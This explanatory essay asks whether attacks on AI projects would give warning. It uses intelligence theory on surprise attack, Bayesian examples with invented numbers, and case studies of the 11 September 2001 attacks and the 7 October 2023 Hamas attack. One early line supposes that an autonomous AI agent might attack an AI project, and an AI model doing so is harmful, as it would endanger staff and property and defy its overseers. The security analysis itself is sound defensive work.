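# Would a serious threat to an AI project give warning? Gradual escalation, secrecy and surprise attack

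## What the argument says, and what counts as warning

In security and intelligence work, warning means knowledge of a coming attack that reaches the target early enough to be useful. Most of the thinking about warning comes from governments and armed forces, and much of it began after attacks they were unprepared for.

AI projects now face a version of the same problem. An AI project is an organisation or programme that builds or hosts advanced AI, including its staff, buildings, computers, data and trained models. An attacker may want to steal, damage or stop any of these. The attacker might be a lone individual, an employee, an armed group, a state, or an AI agent, which is a software system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. People who run or guard such a project may hope that a serious threat would build up in visible stages, so that they could delay expensive protection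 until they saw it coming. They might expect angry articles first, then protests, then perhaps a broken window, with time along the way to hire guards, call the police and tighten the project's network.

Part of the argument's appeal is financial. Davis (2003), a warning specialist who had worked with the CIA since 1956, compares a government to a homeowner who must pay for locks, lights and alarms without being sure that a burglar will ever come. If the homeowner could rely on being warned, most of that spending would be unnecessary.

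### The premises

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Hostility grows in stages. Whoever ends up willing to attack an AI project starts with something milder, such as criticism, a lawsuit or a diplomatic complaint, and moves up over months or years.
2. A serious attack takes preparation. The attacker has to recruit helpers, buy equipment, study the target and rehearse. Many attackers also talk beforehand, and security specialists call it leakage when an attacker discloses the intent to third parties in speech, letters or posts.
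3. These acts leave traces, for instance purchases, travel, odd log-ins or a worried relative.
4. The target, or somebody who will tell the target, can read the traces while there is still time to act.

Therefore a serious threat to an AI project would give warning.

The argument can still work if its premises have exceptions. A defender can miss most of the traces and still be safe, as long as one is clear and comes early. Larger attacks also tend to need more people, money and time, so the argument looks stronger for serious threats than for minor ones.

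According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, a similar belief strongly influenced American thinking for years. It held that evidence of an enemy's last preparations accumulates as the attack approaches, so analysts will give their firmest warning in the final days or hours. People who believe this also expect to know roughly when the attack will come, because they assume that analysts who can tell an attack is probable can also tell that it is near. If they were right, an AI project could wait through the early stages of a threat and respond to the late ones.

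The first premise concerns how an adversary becomes one. The other three concern a particular plan, and all three have to hold. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all three would hold only about half of the time.

So the word "gradual" covers at least three questions, and a case can get a different answer to each:

- Did the hostility grow gradually?
- Could anyone outside the plot see the particular plan?
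- Did the target recognise what it saw?

Hostility can build gradually while the plan of attack stays hidden, as when a state denounces a company in public for two years and then strikes it with a plan known only to a small staff. An employee who copies a trained model might show no hostility at all, even though the access logs record every step of the theft. In that case the plan is visible, but someone has to read the logs to recognise it.

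Some defenders have done well on the second question and still failed on the third. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* summarises work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who argue that American intelligence produced clear warning of the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise it because it contradicted the policies they were pursuing. On this account, better collection would have helped little. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects more generally to sorting warning into success and failure. The three questions above are one way to avoid this, because a defender can do well on one and badly on another.

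### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services distinguish between strategic and tactical warning. Strategic warning means knowing that a given adversary is hostile and likely to attack, but not when, where or how. Tactical warning means knowing about a particular attack in enough detail, and early enough, to stop it or reduce the harm. Warning time is the interval between the first usable warning and the attack.

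Davis distinguishes tactical from strategic warning by the kind of evidence involved. Analysts working on tactical warning look for information about a specific incident, including who will carry it out, the target, the timing and the method. Those working on strategic warning rely mostly on inference, and try to notice that a danger has changed in level or character well before there is any sign of a specific attack. Strategic warning helps a board decide which defences to have, such as a gate, while a guard can use tactical warning to stop someone there.

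Soldiers similarly distinguish between ambiguous and unambiguous warning. In the US Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a speaker's example of ambiguous warning is an army that is visibly mobilising, with no indication of where it will go. Warning is unambiguous only if the defender knows what will happen, when and how, ideally some days ahead, which the speaker calls a really high bar.

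Davis thinks that governments can reduce tactical surprise but never eliminate it. No intelligence service penetrates every plot. Attackers learn from earlier attempts just as defenders do, and a simple deception or a small change of method may be enough for an attack to succeed. Even an analyst with a sound case may fail to persuade officials to act, because they are busy, remember false alarms, and know the drawbacks of needless precautions.

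Strategic warning can also fail. Davis recalls the American intelligence estimate of September 1962, in which analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. The analysts knew how Soviet leaders usually weighed risks, but they did not know how badly informed Nikita Khrushchev was about how serious the United States was in warning against it. Their theory of normal behaviour was good, but this case was an exception. A project that assumes no government would risk bombing a data centre relies on the same sort of theory.

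Davis still puts considerable weight on strategic warning, despite its vagueness. He cites scholars who argue that a government that is prepared but gets no notice of an attack will limit the damage better than one that gets notice but is unprepared. His homeowner cannot know which night a burglar will come, but good lighting deters some burglars, strong locks stop others, and an alarm makes the rest grab what they can and run.

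If the first premise is true and hostility always grows in stages, the target gains strategic warning. It learns that someone is hostile and becoming more so, but not yet when or where they will attack. People who take comfort from the argument usually have tactical warning in mind, which would let them act at the last moment, and for that they need premises two to four. Small Wars Journal applies the CIA's definitions to Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and classes both as tactical surprises. Before Pearl Harbor, Washington had long known of Japan's designs in the Pacific.

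### Signal and noise

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) examines why traces that exist so often go unread. Roberta Wohlstetter wrote the study while working for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and her terms "signal" and "noise" have since become standard. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to a real attack, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Nothing in a report itself marks it as one or the other, but historians can pick out the signals because they know what happened next.

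Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. American intelligence could already read top-secret Japanese codes and had indications that the base was a possible target. But History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that it also had indications pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the Americans less vigilant, and their planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. The evidence was also scattered across several agencies, and nobody at the centre had put it together. Wohlstetter describes some of it as lost in the noise, some as delayed by bureaucracy, and some as withheld because of security requirements.

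The secrecy behind the silenced pieces was the defender's own. Offices that guard their sources closely may keep a signal from the person who could have used it. AI projects also have reasons to be secretive. A security team that has noticed strange traffic may not tell the staff who have noticed a strange visitor, and a company may hesitate to tell a rival about either.

The book's foreword attributes the danger less to misreading the signals than to "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on a few familiar threats that may not be the likely ones. This is a weakness in premise four, which assumes that whoever reads the signals has already thought of the right attack. A guard force that expects protesters will take a stranger with a camera for a protester. People have continued to draw on the argument. The commission that investigated 11 September cited Wohlstetter's book to draw parallels,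 as the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* notes.

According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl, a retired Navy intelligence officer, disputes the common belief that analysis alone can prevent surprise attacks. He compares attacks that succeeded with others that failed, and asks how much tactical intelligence prevention takes. If he is right, a project cannot make up for missing traces by analysing the ones it has more carefully.

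### Attackers who must speak and attackers who need not

Some attackers announce themselves deliberately. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes two uses of violence in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). An attacker using brute force takes, destroys or disables something regardless of what the victim wants, while one using coercion hurts the victim, or threatens to, to change the victim's behaviour.

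Coercion works only if the victim expects the violence and can avoid it by giving way. The victim also has to know what the attacker wants and needs some assurance that complying will bring relief. Schelling quotes a British air marshal, Lord Portal, on the bombing of rebellious tribes between the wars, who said that the tribe had to have an alternative and that the British had to tell it in the clearest terms what that alternative was. Schelling also gives the example of a car at a crossroads. A driver who bluffs his way through depends on the other driver seeing him and wanting to avoid damage to his own car, while a bulldozer can go through regardless.

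*Coercion Theory* (2020) summarizes Schelling's view of such conflicts as a kind of violent communication about intentions and commitment. An attacker's communication also serves as a warning. For example, someone who wants an AI company to cancel a training run has to say so and sound serious.

An attacker who wants the computers destroyed is under no such pressure. Schelling observes that brute force works when someone uses it, and that how much force is needed depends on the opponent's strength. So announcing the attack seems only to hurt the attacker, because a target with notice can add guards, copy its data elsewhere or move its people.

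The phrase "credible threat" obscures the difference because it has two meanings. In strategy, it means a stated conditional threat that its target believes. In security work, it means good reason to believe that someone intends to do harm and is able to. A credible threat in the first sense gives notice by definition. Someone who has that sense in mind will find the argument obvious and may be just as confident about the second sense, even though an attacker can be willing and able to do harm without giving any warning.

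This test is not clear-cut, for two reasons. First, Schelling points out that people often show their power to hurt by using some of it, and that the audience may be someone other than the victim. He reads the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as a message to the survivors in Tokyo. Similarly, an attacker who wants to frighten the whole AI industry might hit one company without notice, which would warn only the others. Second, coercion and brute force can look alike from outside. Schelling says they differ in purpose, but a single attacker may have both purposes, or switch from coercion to force when threats fail. A project that has received threats therefore cannot assume it will be warned of the next step.

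### How secrecy removes warning

In a covert attack, the attacker hides the preparation, their identity or the attack itself from the target. The three main ways of doing this undermine different premises of the argument.

The simplest way to avoid leaving traces is to let few people know. Recruiting and talking produce many of the traces in premise two, so a small plot leaves fewer of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who knows the plan has a 5% chance of giving it away before the attack, independently of the others. The plan then stays secret about 86% of the time if three people know it, and about 8% of the time if fifty do. This is the best argument for expecting large plots to leak. It also explains why organisers of large plots use compartmentation, giving each participant only the part of the plan they need. If a driver believes he is delivering sheds, he can't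 disclose the attack, so fifty people may take part in a plot that only three of them know about.

An attacker uses deception to make the target misread the traces it sees, by supplying false evidence or creating a false calm. For example, an army may hold the same exercise every autumn until its neighbours stop reacting. They can still see the troop movements but no longer treat them as a warning, so even a defender with excellent surveillance can be surprised.

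The third method is to disguise an attack as an accident. If a cooling system fails or a training run produces bad results, engineers will look for a fault, and they will usually be right to. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, made its sabotage look like malfunction. This method weakens the first premise as well as the others. Even an attacker who escalates in stages can keep the lower stages from looking hostile, so that the target sees them as bad luck until the disaster happens.

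### What silence is worth

A project can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how reassured it should be by seeing no signs of a threat. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this approach to an analyst who starts with prior probabilities, updates them as signals arrive, and must choose between raising the alarm and waiting to learn more.

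All of the numbers below are invented. Take some fixed period, say three months, in which the chance of an attack on a project is 1%. Some sign, such as hostile surveillance of the building, appears before 80% of attacks. It also appears in 5% of quiet periods, because tourists and journalists take photographs too. The chance of an attack, given the sign, is

(0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14.

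So the sign raises the chance from 1% to about 14%, but six out of seven alarms will still be false. Silence lowers the chance to (0.20 × 0.01) ÷ (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.2%, which is around a fifth of what it was.

If the attacker is more careful, so that the sign appears before only 20% of attacks, and nothing else changes, then seeing the sign raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 4%, and not seeing it lowers the chance to about 0.8%. A project that watches for three months and sees nothing has therefore learned very little.

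A deceiver may instead flood the target with false signs. In this example, the first figure returns to 80%, and the second, the rate in quiet periods, rises from 5% to 20%.

| Attacker | Sign before an attack | Sign in a quiet period | Chance of attack after a sign | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Secretive | 20% | 5% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Flooding the target with noise | 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.3% |

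Noise spoils the alarms and leaves silence about as reassuring as before. Secrecy spoils both.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that real attacks offer more than one sign. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 40% chance of leaving a trace the project would notice. If the stages are independent, the project will notice at least one trace in about 92% of attacks, so finding none at any stage would be considerable evidence against an attack. False alarms also add up. At 5% for each stage, about 23% of quiet periods would produce at least one. But independence is a strong assumption, and the analyst in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* must also account for correlated signals. An attacker who is disciplined about buying equipment is probably disciplined about recruiting. In the extreme case, where the attacker slips either at every stage or at none, the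 chance of noticing an attack falls from 92% to 40%.

The starting figure of 1% matters as much as anything else in the calculation, and strategic warning can change it. A project that learns a capable adversary has become hostile might put the chance at 10% before looking for any signs. Finding none would then lower it to about 2% for the open attacker, but only to about 9% for the secretive one.

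## The attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners in the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. The men belonged to al-Qaeda, an Islamist organisation that Osama bin Ladin (often spelled bin Laden) led from Afghanistan.

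Much of what the public knows about the plot comes from the 9/11 Commission (2004), a ten-member panel that investigated the attacks for the US government. Its findings complicate the expectation that a serious threat will give warning, because al-Qaeda had been openly hostile for years before the attacks.

### Eight years of escalation

In February 1993, Islamist extremists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people. Bin Ladin publicly declared war on American forces in Saudi Arabia in August 1996. In February 1998, he and several allies called on Muslims to kill Americans anywhere, including civilians. That August, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. In October 2000, two of its members steered a boat full of explosives into the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen, killing 17 sailors.

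The United States had good strategic warning years before the attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, American intelligence agencies predicted in July 1995 that terrorists would attack inside the United States. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points.

The escalation is easier to see now than it was then. Al-Qaeda dates from 1988, but the 9/11 Commission found no intelligence document from before 1999 that described the organisation. The agencies learned only in 1996 and 1997 that bin Ladin's group had taken part in a 1992 attack on a hotel in Yemen and in shooting down American helicopters in Somalia in 1993. Nobody could count these attacks as early steps in an escalation until years later. The courts convicted the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and the Commission thinks this success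 obscured the need to ask what kind of threat they represented.

The earlier attacks were also a poor guide to the size of the next one. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, and anyone extrapolating from the record would have expected another bombing overseas. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote on 4 September that some saw the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. Clarke disagreed, but even he wrote of hundreds of dead when he asked his superiors to imagine the day after an attack.

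### What officials knew in 2001

Reports of planned attacks began to multiply in March 2001. By the end of June, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, Clarke was writing that al-Qaeda's activity had "reached a crescendo" and that a major attack was likely in July. One report described something "very, very, very, very" big. On 5 July the CIA told the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, that al-Qaeda had finished or nearly finished its preparations and that he could expect little further warning.

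In mid-July, new reports suggested that bin Ladin had postponed his plans, perhaps by two months, and on 27 July Clarke told the White House that the surge in reports had stopped. He urged his superiors to stay ready through August. The reporting had peaked some ten weeks before the attack, so an official who expected evidence to keep accumulating until the last hours would have seen no need to stay ready.

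There were many reports, but they contained little about time, place, method or target, and most suggested an attack overseas. Some officials suspected deception. Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, wondered whether bin Ladin was studying how the Americans reacted. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission still could not say for certain that the reports concerned the September plot.

Officials acted on the warnings abroad, where they expected trouble. The United States closed its embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and, with the help of 20 countries, launched operations against cells linked to al-Qaeda. On 2 July the FBI told police forces that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack in the United States, but that it could not rule one out. The CIA briefed domestic agencies three days later, and several of those present understood that they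 were not to send advisories to their field staff. An immigration official asked for a summary she could share but never received one.

President George W. Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered in the President's Daily Brief of 6 August, in an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Ladin or al-Qaeda and the first about an attack inside the country. The CIA's analysts reported that bin Ladin had wanted to strike there since 1997. They also reported that the FBI had seen suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, including surveillance of federal buildings in New York, and had about 70 related investigations under way. They gave no date or target and named nobody in the country whom the FBI could arrest for planning an attack. Much of the material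 was several years old. Bush told the Commission that he took the report as historical and found the 70 investigations heartening. His advisers held no meeting about the report.

More specific evidence was turning up in FBI field offices. In July an agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" were attending flight schools in Arizona, and that bin Ladin might be sending them. He recommended that the FBI list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies, and get visa information on applicants. Nobody acted on his recommendations. He had no particular plot in mind, and he was more worried about bombs on aircraft than about suicide pilots. The Commission doubts that following his advice would have exposed the plot, though it might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

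That lead concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little flying experience who was paying to train on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota. His instructor became suspicious and told the authorities, and immigration officers arrested him on 16 August for overstaying his visa. The Minneapolis agents learned that he held jihadist beliefs, could not explain $32,000 in his bank account, and grew agitated when they asked about his travels near Pakistan, and they suspected a hijacking plot. When someone at headquarters complained that the agents were trying to get people worked up, their supervisor replied that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center.

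The agents knew of no link between Moussaoui and al-Qaeda. Without a connection to a foreign power, they could not get an intelligence warrant to search his laptop, and they doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant. British intelligence learned of a link only on 13 September, when it found out that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, and it shared this the same day. A convicted al-Qaeda bomber who was already cooperating with American investigators also recognised him after the attacks.

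The case of Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi took much longer. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur and knew that he had an American visa, but it lost him in Bangkok. In March it received a cable showing that Hazmi, who had travelled with him, had flown on to Los Angeles, but no one acted on it. The CIA did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist, though doing so might have alerted border officers.

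On 11 June 2001 a CIA analyst who knew about both men's American connections met FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing. The agents asked about photographs of the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but he didn't tell them what he knew because he believed he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

An FBI analyst working at the CIA, whom the Commission calls "Mary", found the cable about Hazmi on 21 August. The government added both men to the watchlist on 24 August, 18 days before the attack and almost 18 months after the cable arrived. The FBI's request to look for Mihdhar went to New York marked "routine", which allowed 30 days, and was assigned to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Even this evidence showed only who the men were and that Mihdhar was probably in the country,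 not what they had come to do.

| Evidence | Who held it | How far up it went before the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat reports, March to August | CIA, FBI, National Security Agency (NSA), White House | The President |
| Daily Brief, 6 August | The President and a handful of senior officials | The President |
| Phoenix memo, July | FBI agents in Phoenix and New York | No manager at FBI headquarters saw it |
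| Moussaoui's arrest, 16 August | FBI in Minneapolis, immigration service, CIA | The head of the CIA, but not the acting head of the FBI |
| Search for Mihdhar and Hazmi, from late August | CIA and a few FBI staff | No real discussion above a deputy section chief |

The President heard that something terrible might happen, while agents in Minneapolis and New York had names to investigate. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, came closest to having both the warning and the names. His staff briefed him on Moussaoui on 23 August under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he saw no connection to al-Qaeda and considered the case the FBI's.

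### How the plot stayed secret

Al-Qaeda kept the plan from most of the people who carried it out. The 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms* relies heavily on the interrogation of two captured organisers, who did not always tell the truth. One was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had proposed the operation to bin Ladin in 1996. The other was Ramzi Binalshibh, who relayed messages between the leadership and the hijackers.

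Mohammed said that al-Qaeda had planned to use 25 or 26 hijackers. At least nine other candidates backed out, could not get travel documents, or lost their places, and 19 men carried out the attacks. Four were pilots, and all four had started or resumed flight training in the United States by early 2001. The other 15 were to storm the cockpits and control the passengers. Thirteen of them arrived only between late April and the end of June 2001, and according to Mohammed they did not learn the full plan before they reached the country. Their instructors had also taught them about truck bombings, so that a captured recruit could not reveal what kind of attack was coming.

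The helpers knew even less. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who wired $114,500 to two of the pilots and later helped nine hijackers through Dubai, reportedly assumed they were part of something big in the United States but did not know the details. A courier carried the date of the attack to Mohammed, apparently without understanding the message. Bin Ladin ordered that the other hijackers not learn the date until the last minute.

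Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers in the United States, met Binalshibh in Germany in January and in Spain in July. Between meetings they communicated by email, instant message and newly bought telephones, posing as students discussing their courses. In their code, "architecture" meant the World Trade Center, "arts" the Pentagon, "law" the Capitol and "politics" the White House. Atta gave the date as a riddle about two branches, a slash and a lollipop, which stood for 11/9.

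Fourteen of the 19 hijackers had obtained new passports, which hid earlier travel to countries where al-Qaeda operated. Otherwise the men did little to hide. They opened bank accounts in their own names, and Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. He rented a room from a man who had friends in the local police and the FBI, but the man noticed nothing worth reporting.

Al-Qaeda still leaked a great deal. During the summer bin Ladin told important visitors to expect attacks soon, and in a speech at a training camp he asked recruits to pray for an attack involving 20 martyrs. Mihdhar told a cousin that bin Ladin was planning five attacks on the United States. Rumours of a coming attack, without details, spread throughout the organisation, and American officials were hearing much the same. Compartmentation limited what most people could reveal, though it did little to stop them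 talking.

Some of the missing facts did not exist yet. Bin Ladin pressed for an attack in May and again in June or July, but Mohammed resisted because the teams were not ready. Atta told Binalshibh in July that he needed five or six more weeks to choose a date. He seems to have settled on one by the third week of August, and the hijackers bought their tickets between 25 August and 5 September. A spy at the top of al-Qaeda could have described the method and the likely targets in June, but nobody could have known the flights until about two weeks before the attack.

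### The Commission's diagnosis

The 9/11 Commission groups the government's failures under imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

It uses "imagination" to mean the routine work of thinking through how an enemy might attack. Several officials had thought of suicide hijackings. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American air travel, included one among their scenarios in August 1999, but they considered it a last resort for hijackers because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" about freeing prisoners. In Schelling's terms, the analysts expected hijackers to use coercion, but the 11 September attackers used brute force.

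Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks. These involved imagining how an enemy might strike, working out which preparations would be visible, collecting information on them, and defending against the most dangerous possibilities. The Commission found that, apart from work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, nobody had regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda. Had the CIA's Counterterrorist Center applied them to attacks using aircraft, the Commission believes, it would soon have noticed that the terrorists needed a suicide pilot able to fly a large jet. Extremists taking flying lessons would then have been a warning sign, and the Phoenix memo and news of Moussaoui's arrest would have reached people already watching for it.

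The Commission faults both the Clinton and Bush administrations for not treating al-Qaeda as a first-rank enemy. Neither retaliated for the bombing of the USS Cole, and bin Ladin may have inferred that attacks on that scale carried no risk. The Commission adds that a major effort is hardest to mount while a problem still seems minor, and that by the time everyone can see the danger, it may be too late. Gradual escalation may therefore give a defender plenty of time to respond but make a major response hard to justify.

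The weakest capabilities were domestic. The FBI's head of counterterrorism had two analysts working on threats from bin Ladin and wished he had 500. Air defence planners had considered hijacked aircraft, but only ones arriving from overseas, which would have left time to send up fighters.

As for management, the Commission compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient without a doctor in overall charge. In December 1998 Tenet wrote that the country was at war with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, thought his instruction applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

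The Commission also lists ten missed operational opportunities. Seven concern Mihdhar and Hazmi:

- In January 2000 the CIA failed to watchlist Mihdhar or tell the FBI about his visa.
- It also made no plan to follow him and his companions beyond Kuala Lumpur.
- In March 2000 it failed to watchlist Hazmi or tell the FBI that he had flown to Los Angeles.
- In January 2001 it did not tell the FBI that a source had placed a leading figure in the Cole bombing at the Kuala Lumpur meeting.
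- In May 2001 a CIA official reread the files and did not alert the FBI.
- In June 2001 FBI and CIA officials did not share everything they knew with the Cole investigators.
- In August 2001 the FBI gave the search too little priority.

The other three date from August 2001. FBI headquarters did not see the significance of Moussaoui. The CIA did not connect Khalid Sheikh Mohammed with "Mukhtar", an unidentified planner in its reports, even after learning that this was his nickname. And neither agency connected the individual cases with the general alarm.

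The Commission does not claim that any one of these would have prevented the attacks. It thinks watchlisting alone probably would not have, because al-Qaeda had carried on when other operatives failed to enter the country, and neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was a pilot. But arresting them might have stopped the plan. According to Binalshibh, the leaders might have called off the operation if they had learned of Moussaoui's arrest.

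### Lost in the noise, or never collected?

Wohlstetter's explanation of Pearl Harbor, that noise hid the signals, seems to fit this case well. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists, so a warning about suicide hijackings would have looked like one more speculative theory.

Erik Dahl disagrees with Wohlstetter about Pearl Harbor and applies the same argument to 11 September. According to Burkett's (2017) summary in *Constructing Cassandra*, Dahl argues that the government had strategic warning but too little tactical intelligence to act on. Wohlstetter's followers would therefore improve analysis and sharing, while Dahl would collect more precise information about individual plots.

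An analyst who could read every file the government held on 31 August would have known that al-Qaeda was planning something very large, that an extremist had been learning to fly a 747, and that two men linked to the Cole bombers had entered the country. She would not have known the date, the flights, the targets or the names of the four pilots. Nobody could have worked out which aircraft to ground from this information, and to this extent Dahl is right.

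But she would have had two suspects who were living under their real names. The 9/11 Commission argues that the authorities could have held both, either for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and might have found other plotters through them. Finding the two suspects by 11 September would still have taken luck. Neither theory quite fits this part. The CIA had collected the cable about Hazmi's flight, and noise did not make it impossible to find, since "Mary" found it in four weeks in her free time. The NSA could also have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database in early 2000, but it was waiting for someone to ask.

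Dahl's other evidence comes from attacks that failed. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) studied such cases, and his 2013 book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. These cases are useful because studying only disasters cannot show what defenders do differently when they succeed. The book also compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in 1942. American codebreakers had learned before Midway where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike. The book also covers the 1993 plot to bomb landmarks around New York, which the FBI stopped because it had an informant inside the group. The defenders at Midway and in New York both had precise information about a particular plan.

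Some of the 227 unsuccessful plots may have failed because the bomb did not work or the plotter changed his mind, rather than because a warning succeeded. Most of the plots may also have been easier to detect than al-Qaeda's. In a later report, Dahl counts 230 unsuccessful attacks or plots in the United States after 11 September, and foreign terrorist organisations directed only 28 of them, about 12%. Any list will also omit undetected plots that the plotters abandoned.

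Warnings that officials reject are also a problem for the theory. Dahl holds that preventing surprise requires intelligence to be collected, analysed and passed to a policymaker who accepts it. According to Burkett, he attributes a policymaker's rejection to intelligence that was not clear or specific enough. Dahl concedes that this standard may seem too high. The explanation also risks being circular, because any warning that officials ignored can afterwards be called not specific enough. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is a harder test, because Israel's intelligence services had obtained a detailed plan and did not believe it.

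Still, the events of 2001 support Dahl's view of how officials behave. START, a terrorism research centre, quotes him as saying that a decision-maker will not accept even great analysis without "some darn solid evidence". His example is the FAA, which received a warning that terrorists might use airliners as bombs and was not convinced. The same government had acted vigorously in December 1999, after Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam driving explosives across the Canadian border. Newspapers and television reported those arrests. The 9/11 Commission observes that people could then put a face to terrorism, and that nearly everything was secret in the summer of 2001. As at Pearl Harbor, the defenders' own secrecy kept the warnings from people who might have helped.

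### Hindsight and unavoidable surprise

All of these judgements suffer from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate the chances of several possible outcomes. People who were told how the war had ended rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

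The Commission's list of ten opportunities is vulnerable to this. The Commission worked backwards from the hijackers, so every item concerns a real lead. Officials at the time also had to deal with leads that went nowhere. On 24 May 2001 alone, they were handling reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and of a cell in Canada. The British received the Moussaoui inquiry along with a large number of other terrorism cases. A Belfer Center policy brief adds that hindsight can reveal missed opportunities but cannot show that taking them would have prevented the attack.

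The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that some intelligence failures are inevitable. He wrote that evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous and that the obvious remedies create problems of their own. A more sensitive warning system, for example, produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive. If an official is given the job of challenging the consensus, colleagues come to treat the challenges as a ritual and ignore them. Reforms weaken as people forget the last disaster. Betts thought that better procedures could make failures somewhat less likely, but that governments should also plan to withstand the surprises they fail to prevent.

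The summer of 2001 illustrates the problem with false alarms. Officials expected an attack on 4 July, and none came that day. The White House maintained the alert, but no government can keep its fleet at sea and its embassies closed indefinitely.

Betts's advice also suggests a different way to use the strategic warning the government did have. The Commission's review of aviation security mentions hardened cockpit doors, which could have been installed without knowing the date, the flights or the hijackers. Atta expected the crew to open the cockpit doors 10 or 15 minutes after take-off. Binalshibh recalled that Atta had no firm plan for what to do if they stayed locked.

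## The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

At 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that had controlled the Gaza Strip since 2007, attacked southern Israel. According to Israeli military findings reported by the news agency JNS, gunmen broke through the border under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. They killed about 1,200 people, mostly civilians, and took 251 hostages.

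American officials never had al-Qaeda's plan for 11 September. Israeli intelligence had held a detailed copy of Hamas's plan for more than a year.

### The plan in Israel's files

Israeli officials called Hamas's attack plan "Jericho Wall". According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, intelligence officers first found a fairly conceptual version in 2018 and obtained a more detailed and operational one in May 2022. Bergman and Goldman's *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago* describes a document of about 40 pages. Under the plan, Hamas would open with a barrage of rockets and use drones to knock out the security cameras and automated machine guns along the border. Gunmen would then cross by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot, take over Israeli towns and storm military bases, including a division headquarters. Hamas followed the plan closely on 7 October, but the document gave no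 date for the attack.

Many military and intelligence leaders saw the plan, but their experts judged that Hamas could not carry out an attack on that scale. Officers in the Gaza division, which guards the border, wrote that they could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan. They had some reason for doubt, because armies write many plans they never use. Even Raed Saad, the Hamas commander who drafted this one, opposed carrying it out. He expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas, and he lost his post after arguing with Hamas leaders Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif.

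Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan regarded it as "force-building", a guide to the kind of army Hamas wanted. The military's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and, without new intelligence, took no extra measures. In November 2022, Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza front, devoted one page of a roughly 60-page document to the possibility of a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". In the command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack, several dozen gunmen would cross at six to eight points. The General Staff worried more about Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets, and most intelligence resources went to that threat.

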